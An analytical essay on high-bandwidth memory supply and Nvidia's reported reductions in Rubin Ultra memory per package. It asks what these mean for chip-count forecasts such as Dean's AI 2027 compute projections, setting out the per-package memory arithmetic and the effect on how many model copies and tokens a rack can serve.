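Computing power has grown slightly faster than Dean forecast for AI 2027, and the industry shipped about twice as much HBM in 2025 as the chips in his forecast would have needed. The shortage therefore doesn't show that he assumed more chips than the memory supply allowed. It would have shown that only if accelerator output had fallen below his forecast while compute dies and packaging lines went unused for lack of HBM.

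Dean's forecast for logic fits the events of 2026 less well, because logic seems to have become scarce sooner than he expected. He expected accelerators to need at most about 40% of TSMC's two most advanced lines by 2027, while SemiAnalysis puts AI chips at nearly 60% of N3 in 2026, though the two figures cover different sets of production lines.

Chip counts also leave out the cost of memory. At TrendForce's average prices, the 288 GB on a Rubin cost about $3,900 in 2026 and will cost $8,500 in 2027. For 12.5 million Rubins, the most that AI 2027 implies for that year, the increase comes to $58 billion. A scenario that fixes a company's budget and uses 2025 prices would overestimate how many chips the company could buy.

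Memory supply is a tighter limit on scenarios with faster growth than AI 2027. If memory makers ship 50–60% more HBM in 2027, a scenario in which the number of accelerators doubles that year needs chips with about a quarter less memory on average, or wafers that would otherwise become DDR5. From 2028 the new factories could remove that limit, and scenarios set in those years depend more on how many factories the memory makers finish than on prices in 2026.

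## How chip designers respond when memory is short

A designer who can't get enough HBM can put less of it on each accelerator. Nvidia has reportedly been preparing to do this with Rubin Ultra, the chip due to follow Rubin in the second half of 2027. The only official memory figure for Rubin Ultra is 1 TB, but the test samples that journalists described in August 2026 carry at most a quarter of that.

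### From 1 TB to a reported 192 or 256 GB

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in March 2025 with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E in 16 stacks, Wccftech reported. That is 64 GB per stack, or sixteen layers of 4 GB dies. Nvidia showed the hardware with the same specifications in March 2026, according to Shilov in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. A new rack called Kyber was to hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages.

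By June 2026, Wccftech had reported that Nvidia was going from 16-high to 12-high stacks because of yield problems at Micron and SK Hynix, which would reduce the chip's memory from the announced terabyte to 768 GB. TrendForce, however, reported that 12-high HBM4E had been the baseline since 2025. Dean's April 2025 forecast fits TrendForce's account, since it already listed 768 GB for one version of the chip. The terabyte may always have been the top of a range.

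In the other change, Nvidia replaced the package of four compute dies with one that has two dies and eight stacks, according to SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* attributes the change to "manufacturing execution concerns", since four dies of nearly the maximum size are hard to connect and cool. The Taiwanese outlet Ctee also reported a two-die package, and Wccftech said the four dies would share a board instead. Neither account gives a memory shortage as the reason.

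TrendForce wrote on August 4 that Nvidia was considering three alternatives to 12-high HBM4E: 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4. It attributed this to the DRAM shortage expected in 2027 and to doubts about when 12-high HBM4E would pass its tests and reach good yields. The Information then reported, citing three people with direct knowledge, that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of the chip. Some of the samples had 192 or 256 GB of memory, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026).

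These two capacities match TrendForce's list exactly if the package has eight stacks, with 3 GB per die for HBM4 and 4 GB for HBM4E.

| Version of Rubin Ultra | Stacks × layers × GB per die | HBM per package | Compute dies | HBM per compute die | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-high HBM4E | 16 × 16 × 4 | 1,024 GB | 4 | 256 GB | Nvidia's announcement |
| 12-high HBM4E | 16 × 12 × 4 | 768 GB | 4 | 192 GB | Wccftech's report |
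| 12-high HBM4E | 8 × 12 × 4 | 384 GB | 2 | 192 GB | Option in TrendForce's report |
| 12-high HBM4 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 GB | 2 | 144 GB | Option in TrendForce's report |
| 8-high HBM4E | 8 × 8 × 4 | 256 GB | 2 | 128 GB | Option, matches a reported sample |
| 8-high HBM4 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 GB | 2 | 96 GB | Option, matches a reported sample |

The match suggests that the reports of a two-die package are right. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* also mentions samples with fewer than the 16 stacks Nvidia announced.

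In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) described a move to the shorter stacks. That would mean 192 or 256 GB, depending on the generation of memory. Nvidia doesn't appear to have confirmed either figure. Its statement "Our roadmap is intact", quoted by Tom's Hardware, answered a separate report about the Kyber rack.

Going from 1 TB to 192 GB would cut memory per package by a factor of 5.3, but the package would also lose half of its compute dies. Memory per compute die would fall by a factor of 2.7, from 256 GB to 96 GB, the same as in the B200. The reduction to two dies and eight stacks per package was apparently made for manufacturing reasons. Only the step from 384 GB to 192 or 256 GB, a factor of 1.5 to 2, looks like a response to scarce memory.

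### More chips from the same memory

If the supply of HBM is fixed, less memory per accelerator means more accelerators. An exabyte is enough for 3.5 million packages at 288 GB and for 5.2 million at 192 GB, or 1.5 times as many.

Wafer supply is fixed in the short run. Going from 12-high to 8-high HBM4 cuts the DRAM dies in a package from 96 to 64, but each package still needs eight base dies. If the memory maker cuts those from its own wafers, the same number of wafers supplies 104 ÷ 72, or 1.44, times as many packages. Shorter stacks also fail less often. If each bond has a 99% chance of success, the better yield adds 4%, which brings the gain back to 1.5 times.

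Counting wafers also changes the comparison between the two samples, because the 192 GB and 256 GB versions both contain 64 DRAM dies. If an HBM4E die takes no more wafer area than an HBM4 die and yields are equal, Nvidia could have the extra 64 GB without making fewer accelerators. The HBM4E die is probably larger, and nobody outside the industry knows its yield yet. This may be why Nvidia is still testing both versions.

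Designers can preserve bandwidth by removing layers instead of whole stacks, because each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins whether it is eight or twelve dies high. The eight-chip Rubin servers, which seem to have lost a stack, also lost bandwidth. TrendForce expects that if Nvidia cuts memory on Rubin Ultra, it will cut layers, because the main aim for that chip is faster memory pins.

TrendForce puts the pin speed at 14–16 gigabits a second with HBM4E and 11–12 with an improved HBM4. With eight stacks, that works out to 29–33 TB/s for HBM4E and 23–25 TB/s for the improved HBM4. The version with the least memory would have a third less capacity than Rubin, but its bandwidth would still be at least 17% higher than Rubin's 19.2 TB/s. But these speeds are targets, and Nvidia lowered the equivalent figure for Rubin as production began.

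Cutting memory per package from 288 GB to 192 GB increases the number of packages by at most a factor of 1.5, because each additional package also needs compute dies and CoWoS capacity. If Nvidia had enough HBM for 5 million packages at 288 GB, the cut would free memory for another 2.5 million. SemiAnalysis' estimate for smartphone wafers implies that all the N3 wafers now going into phones would make about 2.8 million Rubins. If Rubin Ultra uses as much N3 silicon as Rubin, Nvidia would have to take nearly all of those wafers to make the extra packages. TrendForce calls higher shipment volume only a secondary priority for this generation.

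If TSMC can't supply the extra compute dies, cutting an accelerator's memory from 288 GB to 192 GB mostly saves money. At TrendForce's average price for 2027, the memory would cost $5,700 instead of $8,500.

### More GPUs for the same job

Chips with less memory are worse at holding large models. Suppose a model's weights and working memory take up 2 TB. At 288 GB per GPU the operator needs seven GPUs, and at 192 GB the operator needs eleven:

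2,000 ÷ 288 = 6.9, rounded up to 7

2,000 ÷ 192 = 10.4, rounded up to 11

The seven GPUs carry 2,016 GB of HBM and the eleven carry 2,112 GB, so the smaller memory per GPU saves no HBM on this job. The operator also has to buy, power and connect four more GPUs. The eleven GPUs provide 57% more arithmetic and bandwidth, but this is useful only if the job was short of them. Li (2026) writes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud providers may have to reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs.

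### Substitutes for HBM

Designers can also use other kinds of memory, and developers can reduce how much data the memory has to hold, though each approach works for only part of the job.

Nvidia originally chose **GDDR7** memory for Rubin CPX, its prefill chip, but left the chip out of its March 2026 presentation (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*). Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, then said the company had postponed the chip but not dropped the idea (Wccftech, *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*). Industry sources cited by Digital Today consider GDDR7's bandwidth and capacity too low even for prefill in real use, and also describe its supply as unstable.

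Nvidia has since restarted CPX, this time with 168 GB of HBM4 per chip, and plans to begin production in the first quarter of 2027, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, as 李 reports in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. Kuo says Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin. Such a pair would carry 456 GB of HBM, 21% less than two Rubins. With the original GDDR7 design, it would have carried 288 GB, half as much as two Rubins. The new design therefore saves less than half as much HBM as the original, and it adds to HBM demand if customers buy it in addition to their Rubins rather than in place of some of them.

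**On-chip SRAM** is memory made of transistors on the compute die itself. It is much faster than HBM, but a chip has room for only megabytes of it. According to Wccftech, Nvidia now lists the Groq 3 LPU, a processor built around SRAM, in the Rubin line-up, and Tom's Hardware suggests it may have replaced CPX. With an illustrative half a gigabyte of SRAM per chip, the 2 TB job above would need 4,000 chips. SRAM chips therefore make most sense for small models, or for the part of a large model's work where speed matters most. They also use logic wafers, so they move the shortage from memory makers to chip foundries.

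**LPDDR and flash.** Intel's planned Crescent Island accelerator uses up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X and doesn't need HBM, according to a Wccftech headline. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, those 480 GB take about as much area as 160 GB of HBM. But LPDDR5X is slower. At 1.2 TB/s, the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Vera CPU, the chip would take 0.4 seconds to read all 480 GB. If each token required reading the full memory, a user would get two or three tokens a second.

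LPDDR works better for storing paused agents' caches. If agents spend half their time waiting for tools, an operator who moves the idle caches out of HBM can serve twice as many agents with the same HBM cache space. But LPDDR5X is also in short supply, so much so that Nvidia reportedly halved the amount in its Rubin racks. Flash doesn't use DRAM wafers, but it is even slower than LPDDR.

**Lower precision** shrinks a model's weights by storing them in fewer bits, which requires no new hardware. Suppose 1.6 TB of the 2 TB job is weights at 8 bits each. At 4 bits, the weights take up 0.8 TB and the whole job takes 1.2 TB. Seven GPUs with 192 GB each are then enough again, so the smaller memory would not require any extra GPUs.

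Storing weights at lower precision saves memory only once, however. Developers already run many large models at 4 bits, Dean assumed 4 bits for AI 2027, and going much lower tends to make a model's answers worse. Lower-precision weights also don't shrink the KV caches, which take up most of the memory when agents have long sessions.

### Does the extra memory requirement disappear?

A forecaster who multiplies a chip count by 288 GB, or by 1 TB, assumes that memory per chip is fixed. If designers instead adjust memory per chip to fit the supply, the industry can still make the forecast number of chips. Besides Nvidia, several cloud companies are considering less HBM for their own next chips, according to TrendForce.

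The commentator aaig argues the opposite in *The memory trade doubts*. Arithmetic capacity per accelerator grows two to three times per generation, while bandwidth per stack grows by perhaps half. Each generation therefore needs more stacks to keep the two in balance, and a designer who leaves them out is selling arithmetic capacity that customers can't use.

This argument seems right about bandwidth but weak about capacity. If arithmetic grows 2.5-fold and bandwidth per stack grows 1.5-fold, a designer needs 1.67 times as many stacks to keep bandwidth in proportion to arithmetic. If the new stacks are 8 dies high instead of 12, that takes only 11% more DRAM dies. Bandwidth per stack also sometimes grows faster, as it did from the B300 to Rubin, when it rose 2.4-fold.

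The more serious worry is that spreading the same HBM over more racks uses more of it for duplicate weights, because every group of linked GPUs needs its own copy. The earlier estimate of running copies for AI 2027, with 10 trillion weights and 25 GB of cache per running copy, shows how much this matters. All the GPUs below have Rubin's bandwidth, and bandwidth limits their speed.

| | Two racks at 288 GB per GPU | Three racks at 192 GB per GPU | Two racks at 192 GB per GPU |
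|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 144 | 216 | 144 |
| HBM | 41.5 TB | 41.5 TB | 27.6 TB |
| Running copies | 1,090 | 890 | 600 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 74 | 111 | 111 |
| Tokens per second, total | 81,000 | 99,000 | 66,000 |

With the same total HBM, putting less on each GPU allows 50% more GPUs, but together they generate only 23% more text and run 18% fewer copies at once. The cut is therefore worthwhile for an operator who wants output or speed, but harmful for one who wants to run as many agents as possible at the same time.

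The last column shows the case where HBM isn't the limit. If TSMC can make only 144 GPUs, cutting their memory reduces the number of copies by 45% and the amount of text by 18%.

The result depends heavily on the size of the model. With 20 trillion weights, three racks at 192 GB would run 58% fewer copies than two racks at 288 GB and generate 37% less text. The two setups would generate the same amount of text at about 15 trillion weights. Above that, spreading the same memory over more chips generates less text, even if the extra chips are free.

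Linking more GPUs together would help because they could share one copy of the weights. With 144 packages in a group instead of 72, the break-even point would double to about 30 trillion. That was one attraction of the Kyber rack, but SemiAnalysis now expects the rack to slip to 2028 because of problems with its circuit boards (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). If Nvidia ships Rubin Ultra with less memory and without Kyber, both changes will hurt very large models.

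Designers' flexibility seems to remove most of the conflict between a scenario's number of chips and the memory supply, but each chip loses some useful capacity. The loss is small for models that take up little of a rack and large for models that nearly fill one.

### What forecasters can take from roadmaps

In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to take most of the HBM in 2027, in part because Rubin Ultra would carry 1 TB per package. A million of the announced packages, with 4 million compute dies in total, would have needed 1.02 EB. The same number of dies in two-die packages with 192 GB each needs 0.38 EB, so the original figure is 2.7 times too high.

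Extending the past trend does no better. Capacity per chip grew 53% a year up to the B300, and two more years at that rate would give about 670 GB in late 2027, well above every two-die version in TrendForce's list. Even the 384 GB that TrendForce assumed in its June 2026 forecast may be twice the final figure.

Total HBM supply is easier to forecast a year ahead than memory per chip, because it depends on wafers and factories that already exist or are under construction. It is therefore better to estimate supply first and then divide it by the number of chips. The lowest supply estimate for 2027 is 5.4 EB. After packaging losses and the lag between packaging and sale, about 4.8 EB of that would be in chips sold that year. AI 2027 implies at most 12.5 million two-die packages, so each could have 384 GB.

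By this calculation, the memory supply would support Dean's chip numbers using the 12-high HBM4E version of Rubin Ultra, with no cut in memory per package. Nvidia is nevertheless testing smaller versions, which suggests that the industry wants to build more chips than AI 2027 assumes, or that HBM4E is running late. The same supply would equip about 17 million packages at 288 GB or 25 million at 192 GB.

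Extrapolating the cut would also be a mistake. 권 reports that SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity within five years and will develop HBM4 and HBM4E with Nvidia in several configurations. If new factories bring prices down in 2028, Nvidia could return to taller stacks without redesigning the compute dies. For a scenario set in 2029, a range of 192 GB to 1 TB per package probably reflects the uncertainty better than any single number.
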